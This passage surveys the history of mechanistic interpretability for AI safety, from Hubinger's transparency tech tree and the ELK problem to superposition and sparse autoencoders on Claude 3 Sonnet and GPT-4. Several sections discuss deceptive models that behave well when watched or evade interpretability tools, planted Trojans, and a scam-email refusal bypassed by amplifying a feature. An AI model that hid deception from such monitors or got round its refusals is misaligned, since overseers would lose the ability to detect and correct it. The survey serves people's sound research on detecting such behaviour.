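All four depended on his unusual belief that people could fully reverse-engineer a network. He thought the result might be as long as the Linux kernel's source code but still readable. He also expected models to become easier to interpret as they improved, until they reached about human level and began to use concepts foreign to people. His evidence included InceptionV1 being easier to interpret than AlexNet, which is thin support for a claim about all future models. The language models his team studied next had far fewer neurons with a clear meaning.

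### Hubinger's ranking

In June 2022 Hubinger published *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, which ranked the field's goals by difficulty. He thought that unless developers could see how training changed a model's internals, they would have to get those internals right on the first try, and he doubted that people could do that.

His main distinction was between best-case and worst-case transparency. A researcher who works out what one attention head does has achieved best-case transparency, because she can choose a head that is easy to understand. Worst-case transparency means being able to tell whether a property, such as a plan to deceive, exists anywhere in the model.

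| Level | Question | Hubinger's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do individual parts of a model do? | The circuits work had made progress |
| 2 | Why do those parts form in training? | Some progress, such as the work on induction heads |
| 3 | Can developers train on a tool's output without making the tool wrong about those parts? | Almost no progress |
| 4 | Does a given fact or algorithm exist anywhere in the model? | Very little progress |
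| 5 | Why did it form in training? | Would reveal unintended goals as they develop |
| 6 | Can developers train a model not to have it? | Would put a solution to alignment within reach |
| 7 | Can researchers answer questions 4 and 5 for a model that tries to evade their tools? | Extremely difficult |
| 8 | Can developers train deception out of such a model? | The "holy grail" |

Levels 4 to 6 assume that the model is not deceptive, and researchers who have reached only level 4 or 5 cannot check that assumption. For level 6, Hubinger proposed a workaround in which developers prevent something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, before the model becomes deceptive. This works only if the model cannot become deceptive in another way.

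His example of early level 4 work was Meng and colleagues' attempt to locate facts in GPT. Hase and colleagues later found that the tracing method Meng's group used did not predict where an edit would succeed.

### Nanda's list

Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments for interpretability in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, several of them from Hubinger's account of Olah's views. Nanda, who then worked at Anthropic, had a small discussion group rate them, and cautioned that the ratings were off the cuff. The group gave its highest rating to the argument that interpretability would speed up other safety research by showing why a model gives bad answers. Auditing for deception came second and auditing a finished model third. Microscope AI, help for regulators, and trust between rival developers received the lowest ratings.

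The group disagreed about whether to use the tools during training. Nanda thought training a model to satisfy a tool would make the tool unreliable. He was more hopeful about audits, because a model gets no feedback on how its internals represent its thoughts. He wrote that if aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to hide a deceptive thought from them. Others replied that a model might learn to act on habit and rarely think about deception. They preferred to use the tools during training, when a model's early deception would be too crude to evade the tools and might never become sophisticated.

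Commenting on Nanda's list, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also leaned toward using the tools in training, because an audit reduces risk only if people then cooperate to act on the result. He did not think researchers had to choose between the two uses.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed part of the problem as a puzzle called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series with the best-looking forecast. In one series, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video looks perfect, although the predictor may well represent the theft to make the forecast.

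To find out, people could train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Two kinds of reporter would fit the training answers equally well if people supplied those answers only in cases they could judge. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer. A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness, since it may learn what the labelers believe instead of what the model represents.

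Christiano and his colleagues tried to find a counterexample, however unlikely in practice, to every solution they thought of, and no solution survived. ELK still attracted researchers outside the AI safety community. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a 2023 workshop for AI researchers whose organizer was surprised by how much interest ELK drew.

### A probe for truth without labels

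Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human labels altogether. They turned each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and recorded a model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activation for each kind of statement, so that a probe could not simply detect the word "yes". They then trained a linear probe p, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimize

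L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the team tried both and reported the higher accuracy. They also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to encourage false answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by 9.5 points while the probe's accuracy stayed high. This test is more relevant to ELK than the average gain because it concerns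 what a model represents when its output is wrong.

In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar, Shah and other researchers at Google DeepMind showed that a probe can minimise the loss by detecting many properties besides truth. Suppose each question is whether a film review is positive, and each review ends with the opinion of someone called Alice. Let h be 1 if Alice thinks the review is positive and 0 if she doesn't. A probe that outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻ has a loss of zero, whatever the review says. The same is true of any other yes/no property of the question. A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain the right direction, so the team tested whether it happens in practice. They added a random opinion from Alice to film reviews, and the probe learned to detect her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is much like the human simulator that Christiano's team had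 worried about.

### Casper's demand for useful tools

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, objected in 2023 that the field had few practical results. He argued in his 12-post *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that tools meant to help align powerful AI should already be more useful on real problems. He criticized mechanistic interpretability for relying on toy tasks, hand-picked examples and too much human effort. He also wanted researchers to hold interpretability tools to the same standard as other methods, giving them no extra credit for looking inside the network if a simpler technique finds a fault just as well.

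Casper discussed one such test on the AXRP podcast. He and his colleagues planted Trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong answer, in an image classifier and checked whether interpretability tools could help people find them. Because the researchers know which triggers they planted, they can tell when a plausible explanation is wrong. Attribution methods often failed to highlight the trigger even in images that contained it.

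Shah agreed that practical tasks expose researchers' mistakes, because people who misunderstand a model will fail at them. But some of his colleagues thought the work best suited to a practical task would do less to solve basic problems such as superposition. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, considers the related view that improving models is a better use of effort than analyzing them. He replies that even someone who prefers to wait should hope others are doing the analysis. Both arguments justify some basic research, but neither is evidence that the tools work. Orgad, Barez and colleagues later made a demand close to Casper's in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, proposing to judge the research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

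### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, went through Nanda's list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) and rejected most of it. He argued that another method would probably work better for almost any goal on the list. Auditors were already testing GPT models by talking to them, and people had found ways around the safeguards without examining the models' internals. Interpretability had not helped researchers predict much either. They noticed grokking first, for example, and explained it afterwards.

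He considered detecting deception out of reach for interpretability. Finding the circuit for identifying indirect objects took great effort and did not suggest how to find deception. A model might also have no deceptive plan to discover, because it could behave well whenever someone was watching and form a plan only when an opportunity arose.

Segerie also did not think that listing all of a model's features would make it safe. A feature that responds to guns might help the model build a weapon or recognize one in a photograph, and harmless parts can combine to produce dangerous behavior. He preferred to keep models reasoning in plain English that people could monitor. He also wanted more work on evaluations and regulation, because people understand atomic bombs and are still in danger from them, and the same could be true of AI.

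In the comments on Segerie's post, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, objected that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. He thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, though he agreed that too many junior researchers had chosen it. Shah called interpretability a bet on new capabilities for safety researchers, such as letting two AI debaters criticize each other's internal reasoning. On deception, Hubinger expected the alternatives to be even harder, because a model need not write down its deception in a form people can read.

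Ngo's reply is a good reason to fund some research whose uses nobody can foresee, but it applies to almost any young science, so it cannot show how much to fund. Segerie's examples show what the tools of 2023 could not do, but they are weaker evidence about later tools. In a later review of his post, he conceded that he had been too confident that nobody could list a model's features. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task.

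### Does understanding speed up AI?

Understanding a network better may also help people build a more powerful one. Zeiler and Fergus had improved AlexNet in 2013 after looking at its filters. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* cited new architectures inspired by induction heads and a method, similar to an interpretability technique, for making language models run faster. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged researchers to keep such insights private.

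Olah had accepted in 2019 that his work would probably speed up AI somewhat. According to Hubinger, Olah thought this would happen mainly if deliberate design worked better than automated trial and error. In that case developers would also understand their models better, and he expected this benefit to outweigh the harm. If trial and error worked better, he thought interpretability would do little to speed up AI but would still be useful for audits.

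Segerie came to think he had probably been wrong to call public interpretability research harmful, since it had not noticeably advanced AI. That is reassuring, but part of the explanation is disappointing, since tools that do little for safety are also unlikely to do much for capabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, still lists faster progress in capabilities among the risks.

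### Complete and partial understanding

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in a comment on Segerie's post that mechanistic interpretability had to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful. Researchers would have to be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of what training had put into it. Roughly, an AI rebuilt from the explanations should perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. He estimated that explaining a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He judged that the curve-detector work, one of the field's most careful studies, fell far short of 90%.

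Hopes such as Olah's readable program, a full inventory of dangerous features, and most of Hubinger's worst-case levels require something close to this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, again called for reliable audits in a 2025 essay.

Other hopes for interpretability require much less understanding of the model. A researcher who finds out why a model gives one bad answer can help fix it without understanding the rest of the model. One clear example of a model pursuing an unintended goal would be evidence that the danger is real. Probes and other tools that test for a single property can also help without an account of every component, and Greenblatt thought such work had a clearer path to being useful.

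Auditors may need to understand less of a model to detect deception than to rule it out. Nanda thought they might detect it by examining random parts of the model. If they understood a random 20% of its components and deception involved ten of them, they would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of understanding at least one of the ten. If it involved only one, the chance would be 20%. They would also have to recognize that component's role in the deception. Auditors who found nothing could not rule out deception unless they understood nearly the whole model.

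## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis, 2018 to 2023

The circuits team's example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found that images optimized to excite it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate, recognizable things, so the neuron does not detect some subtle property that cats and cars share.

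The method that had worked for the curve detectors fails on such polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron that responds to both cats and cars connects to a later neuron with a weight of +2. Cats might be evidence for whatever the later neuron detects, or cars might be, and the weight alone does not show which. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

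The circuits team found a clue to how these neurons arise in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing did not come from a failure to distinguish them from dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and conjectured that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually still distinguish them.

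### Word senses and compressed sensing

The idea is older than the circuits work. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and suggested that the vector for an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings. For "spring", this would be

v(spring) ≈ a · v(season) + b · v(coil) + c · v(water source)

They extended this to a large stock of basic topics, of which any one word uses only a few.

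Mathematicians had already worked out when such sums can be undone. A space with m dimensions can hold only m directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with m. Research on compressed sensing had shown that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a shorter summary if most of the numbers are zero, although this is impossible in general. For a list of n numbers with at most k nonzero, the summary's length must be roughly proportional to k log(n/k). With a million possible features and ten present at once, k log(n/k) is only about 115.

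### Two features in one number

None of this showed that training would lead a network to store features this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to check. They used artificial data, because nobody knows the true list of features in a real network. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and tries to rebuild the original:

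h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimizes the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

In the smallest case, two features share one number. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the network outputs (0.8, 0), which is correct. If only the second is present, at 0.5, then h = −0.5 and the output is (0, 0.5), also correct. If both are present at 0.8, they cancel and the network outputs (0, 0). The ReLU is essential because without it the first input would produce (0.8, −0.8), a large error on the second feature, which was absent.

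The alternative is to use the whole number for the first feature and always guess the second feature's average value. If both features are equally important and each is present with probability p = 1 − S, this strategy has an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both features has an expected error of p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error when storing one feature | Error when storing both |
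|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

When features are rare, collisions are much rarer still, so sharing a dimension gives a clearly lower error. The two error formulas cross at p = 4/7, where the best of these strategies changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps when they trained networks on features of different sparsity and importance. Each feature was either ignored, stored in superposition or given its own dimension, and they called the sharp boundaries between these outcomes phase changes. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who solved a version of the two-feature case exactly, found that at least one of the transitions is smooth.

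### Five features in two dimensions

How the network stores five features of differing importance in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When every feature is always present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and each pair works like the example above. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

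Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1, its two neighbors receive cos 72° ≈ 0.31, even though they are absent. The other two receive −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. A negative bias can remove the 0.31 as well, but it also makes the network underestimate features that are only weakly present. With many equally important features, the team also found triangles and tetrahedra. They suspected this pattern was partly peculiar to their model because it seemed too elegant.

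The list h can be rotated without changing the outputs, so its individual entries are not neurons in the usual sense. To study neurons, the team trained a network with 40 of them to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, a few neurons represented several, and when each feature was present only 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels of rarity, the neurons for the most important features still tended to represent only one feature each. The network was thus calculating with features in superposition as well as storing them.

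Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated many of the basic results. But the team had set up its experiments with rare features and more features than dimensions, conditions that favor superposition, and said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. As evidence for the theory, the team pointed out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that earlier layers detect. This pattern is consistent with the theory but did not test it, because researchers already knew about those neurons.

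### Evidence from language models

Earlier in 2022, an Anthropic team that included Elhage and Olah had tried to discourage superposition in language models. They replaced the nonlinear function in the MLPs with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

In a layer of four neurons, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) turns inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and inputs of (4, 4, 4, 4) into (1, 1, 1, 1). It therefore shrinks a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature on one neuron. People who read the texts that most activated each neuron could make sense of more neurons in models with SoLU than in ordinary models. But these models needed an extra rescaling step to restore performance, and this step may have let other features remain in superposition at low activations.

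Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in seven ordinary language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use at most k neurons and varied k to see how many neurons each feature needed.

Their best example was the phrase "social security", which the models receive as two tokens although it means something different from either word. For 21 such phrases, the team found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the phrase from others containing just one of its words. On a wider range of text, though, these neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other phrases observed. Each neuron responded to a different set of phrases, but only "social security" strongly activated all three.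 This scheme suits two-word phrases because only one can end at a given position, so the model never has to represent two of them there at once. The evidence that the models use such sums is only correlational.

A researcher could easily have missed that one of these neurons was polysemantic. When the team searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only that list might have concluded that the neuron detects the German word for beauty.

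Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seemed to have one meaning, mostly in the middle layers, including one for French text. Setting a single neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The toy model would predict dedicated neurons for features this important. The team stressed that nobody could prove such a neuron had only one meaning, because a rare enough second meaning would not show up in a sample.

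### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Inspecting neurons by hand was too slow to cover a whole model, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Given passages marked with a neuron's activations, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on, such as references to films and entertainment. It then predicted the neuron's activations on text using only that explanation, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real values.

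OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half the variance in activation for 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so some of the failures were due to GPT-4's limitations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method also worked less well on larger models.

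*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) cast doubt on even the explanations that scored well. It tested whether a neuron activated on all and only the texts that its explanation described, and whether it had a causal role in how the model used the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. Few neurons in GPT-2, then, had a simple meaning that this method of explanation could find. Superposition would produce this result, but so would other causes.

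### Polysemanticity without superposition

Lawrence Chan, who had helped develop causal scrubbing, complained in 2024 that researchers and funders often used "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably. Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. It requires that features correspond to directions and that there are more features than dimensions.

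A network might instead have enough neurons for all its features but mix them anyway. If two neurons have the activations 2x + y and x + 2y, both respond to both features. Doubling the first activation, subtracting the second and dividing by 3 gives x exactly, and a similar calculation gives y, even when both features are present. The features are not in superposition, and a researcher only needs to find better axes. Chan doubted that this could explain neurons that respond to plainly unrelated features.

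Features also might not correspond to directions. If they did, scaling up all of a layer's activations should strengthen its features without changing which ones are present. But researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, found that rescaling one layer of InceptionV1 could change what the later layers represented.

Gurnee and colleagues also suggested that a probe might need several neurons because the feature it targets is a combination of simpler ones. A model with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" does not need another for living female soccer players. A probe for that category would do badly with one neuron and well with three, just as it would under superposition.

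A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept it represents. A neuron that tracked entropy would respond both when a gas warmed up and when two gases mixed, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see no connection and call it polysemantic.

Chan had not shown that any of his alternatives explained polysemantic neurons in a real model, and he thought superposition probably caused a substantial share of them. Distinguishing superposition from these alternatives still matters in practice, because methods for finding better axes usually assume a small number of features. They could work on the easy cases without resolving superposition.

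### Three ways out

In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues called superposition perhaps the most significant obstacle to the success of mechanistic interpretability, though researchers challenged the evidence for it again in 2026. Superposition would explain why the MLPs had been hard to analyze. It also made it harder to list all of a model's features, which seemed necessary for ruling out dangerous behavior. Elhage and colleagues expected such a list to include features for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent lying, but they hoped to show that these features played no part in particular circuits. Overlapping directions could also make simpler checks unreliable. If an activation points partly along a known direction for deception, the cause may be an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with it.

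"Toy Models of Superposition" proposed three remedies. The first was to train models without superposition. In the toy models, penalizing the total size of the activations was enough, but it raised the error. The loss of performance could be large in a language model, because many of the facts it learns, such as those about obscure people, come up less than once in a million tokens. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, might reduce this loss because they can add neurons with less extra computation. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger later trained toy models whose neurons each had one meaning, and in some cases they found no loss of performance.

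Researchers could instead train the model as usual and then search its activations for more directions than it had neurons. This would not harm performance, but nobody knew how many directions to look for. Elhage and colleagues imagined that for a large model, researchers might have to break down a table of activations for millions of neurons across billions of tokens into a thousand times as many features as neurons.

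The last option was to combine the two by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then searching it for directions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture soon had preliminary success with the search method. They generated artificial data from features they had chosen, then recovered those features with a sparse autoencoder.

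## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, 2023 to 2025

The method that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had tried on artificial data grew out of research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns from which they could rebuild any patch of a natural photograph by adding a few together. An algorithm learned the patterns from photographs, and most were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite cells in the brain's visual cortex. Researchers call such a set a dictionary, and they call the approach sparse coding because each patch uses only a few entries.

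Sanjeev Arora's group later used sparse coding to break word embeddings into about 2,000 basic topics, with at most five per word. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied the approach to a transformer's residual stream.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

Classic sparse coding searches for the best few dictionary entries separately for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that picks the entries in one step. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) preferred SAEs because they can process billions of activations and are only about as powerful as one layer of a language model. The limited power is an advantage because a thorough search might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations.

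Researchers first record activations x from one place in a language model. The SAE's encoder turns each x into a much longer list that is mostly zeros:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the list:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each i is one dictionary entry. The direction dᵢ is what the entry adds to the activation, fᵢ is how much of it to add, eᵢ is the pattern the encoder looks for, and b and cᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of them except the length of dᵢ, which stays at 1, to minimize

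L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active entries, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more entries than neurons can rebuild the same activation in many ways. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, and also 2 times the third. The penalty is 2.8λ for the first version and 2λ for the second, so training favors the second, which uses only one entry.

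Researchers usually call the dictionary's entries features. This name implies that the entries match what the model itself represents, but the training procedure does not test whether they do.

### Shrinkage and three remedies

The penalty depends on how large the entries are as well as how many are active. If a feature's true value is 1 and λ is 0.2, the SAE minimizes

(1 − f)² + 0.2f

The correct answer, f = 1, gives a loss of 0.2. The loss is lowest at f = 0.9, where it is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. Every active entry in this example comes out 0.1 too small, and a feature with a true value of 0.1 is set to zero.

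In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the sparsity penalty. They used TopK, a method Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced in 2013, which keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide which entries are active and another to estimate their values, so the sparsity penalty does not shrink the estimates. JumpReLU SAEs set every value below a threshold to zero and leave larger values unchanged.

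Each remedy has a weakness. With k = 2, a TopK SAE turns (1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) into (1.0, 0.9, 0, 0), which discards a feature almost as strong as the ones it keeps. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 would keep all three strong features, but thresholds are awkward to train because an entry's output jumps at the threshold.

Gao and colleagues found that all these versions beat the original at combining low error with few active entries, and that TopK did best overall. They also measured the shrinkage by keeping the same entries active and readjusting their values to reduce the error. The values rose on average in the original SAEs but not in TopK ones. The adjustment closed only part of the gap between the two, so the original SAEs must also have been activating worse entries.

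Low error does not guarantee meaningful features, though. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild any activation with one entry by having an entry for every possible activation, but such a dictionary would explain nothing.

### The first dictionaries for language models

Two groups published results within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored the features' interpretability with OpenAI's automated method for explaining GPT-2's neurons. The features scored far higher than individual dimensions, random directions or the directions found by principal component analysis, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the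 last one.

The team suspected that the scoring was part of the cause, because late features may be easiest to describe by their effect on the output, which the explaining model was not given. Gao and colleagues later found that scores can also be too high. A feature that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" can earn a high score for the explanation "stop", which is much too broad.

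Cunningham's team also removed a feature that fired on apostrophes, which mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. On the indirect-object task, they needed to edit fewer features than principal components to change the model's answer.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, had first tried to train language models without superposition. They gave up because neurons remained polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron to distinguish four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one context, the model gets that token right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that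 fires for two contexts, although nothing is in superposition.

They turned to SAEs and applied them to a very small model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron was similar, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages, so someone who inspected only neurons would have missed the feature. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and an SAE found a feature in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

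The team had chosen that feature because Arabic script is easy to identify, so they also rated a wider sample. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that the unit was quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not even guess what it represented. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Scores from a single team member are weak evidence by themselves, but automated scoring with Claude, Anthropic's language model, also ranked features above neurons.

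A dictionary might only reflect patterns in the training text. To test this, the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the team could not make sense of most of the rest. Saliency maps had failed a similar test in 2018.

Larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three features did. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. The model had learned a distinction they had not thought to look for. Because the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary, there may be no single correct list.

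Both groups were hopeful. Cunningham and colleagues presented their work as a step toward listing all of a model's features and so ruling out dangerous behavior. Bricken and colleagues expected much of the field's agenda to depend on "succeeding at a difficult engineering and scaling problem". Popular writers were excited too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* joked that Anthropic claimed to have looked inside an AI "and seen its soul". It also raised the concern that an SAE for a leading model might cost as much to train as the model, and that an AI used to explain the features of a dangerous one might give false answers.

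### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features.

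One feature fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times the highest value observed, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version, "Golden Gate Claude", for a day, and it became the best-known demonstration in the field. In a blog post on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote of "big advances" in interpretability.

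The demonstration shows that the direction can control what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence of what the feature ordinarily does, because an activation ten times the natural maximum could affect the model in ways that normal activations do not.

The team tested another feature more thoroughly. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in code in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other mistakes, so the team concluded that it represented errors in code. When they raised its activation, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they made its activation strongly negative, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

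*Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports that most features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

The dictionary was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought the layer probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, so a full inventory seemed likely to take a great deal of computing power.

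Some of the features concerned deception, biological weapons or scams. Claude normally refused to write an email asking for money under false pretenses, but wrote one when the team amplified a feature for scam emails. In another test, the team told the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. When the team amplified a feature for internal conflict, the reply instead gave the word and stated that the model could not forget it.

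Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude too much from the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. They found that SAE features steered the model better than directions calculated from one or a few labeled examples, but left open whether this would matter in practice. In later comparisons, better-trained probes outperformed SAEs.

### What GPT-4 lost

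In June 2024 Gao and colleagues reported training a TopK SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its entries were dead. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The usual way of reporting this loss would have made the dictionary look nearly perfect. Bricken's team had set the activations to zero, measured how much worse the predictions became, and reported how much of that damage the SAE avoided. Their main dictionary scored 79%. By the same measure, OpenAI's scored 98.2%. But erasing the residual stream ruins a model so completely that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. (Bricken's team had erased only an MLP, which is a less flattering baseline.)

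OpenAI's 10% was well short of Ryan Greenblatt's standard of 90% of training compute, and OpenAI measured it at a single layer, before anyone tried to explain the entries. Gao and colleagues added that many entries, especially for GPT-4, still lacked a single clear meaning.

Few outside researchers could train dictionaries of this size. In summer 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for its openly available Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training it took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Academics could now test claims about SAEs, including later criticisms, on the same dictionaries.

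### From features to circuits

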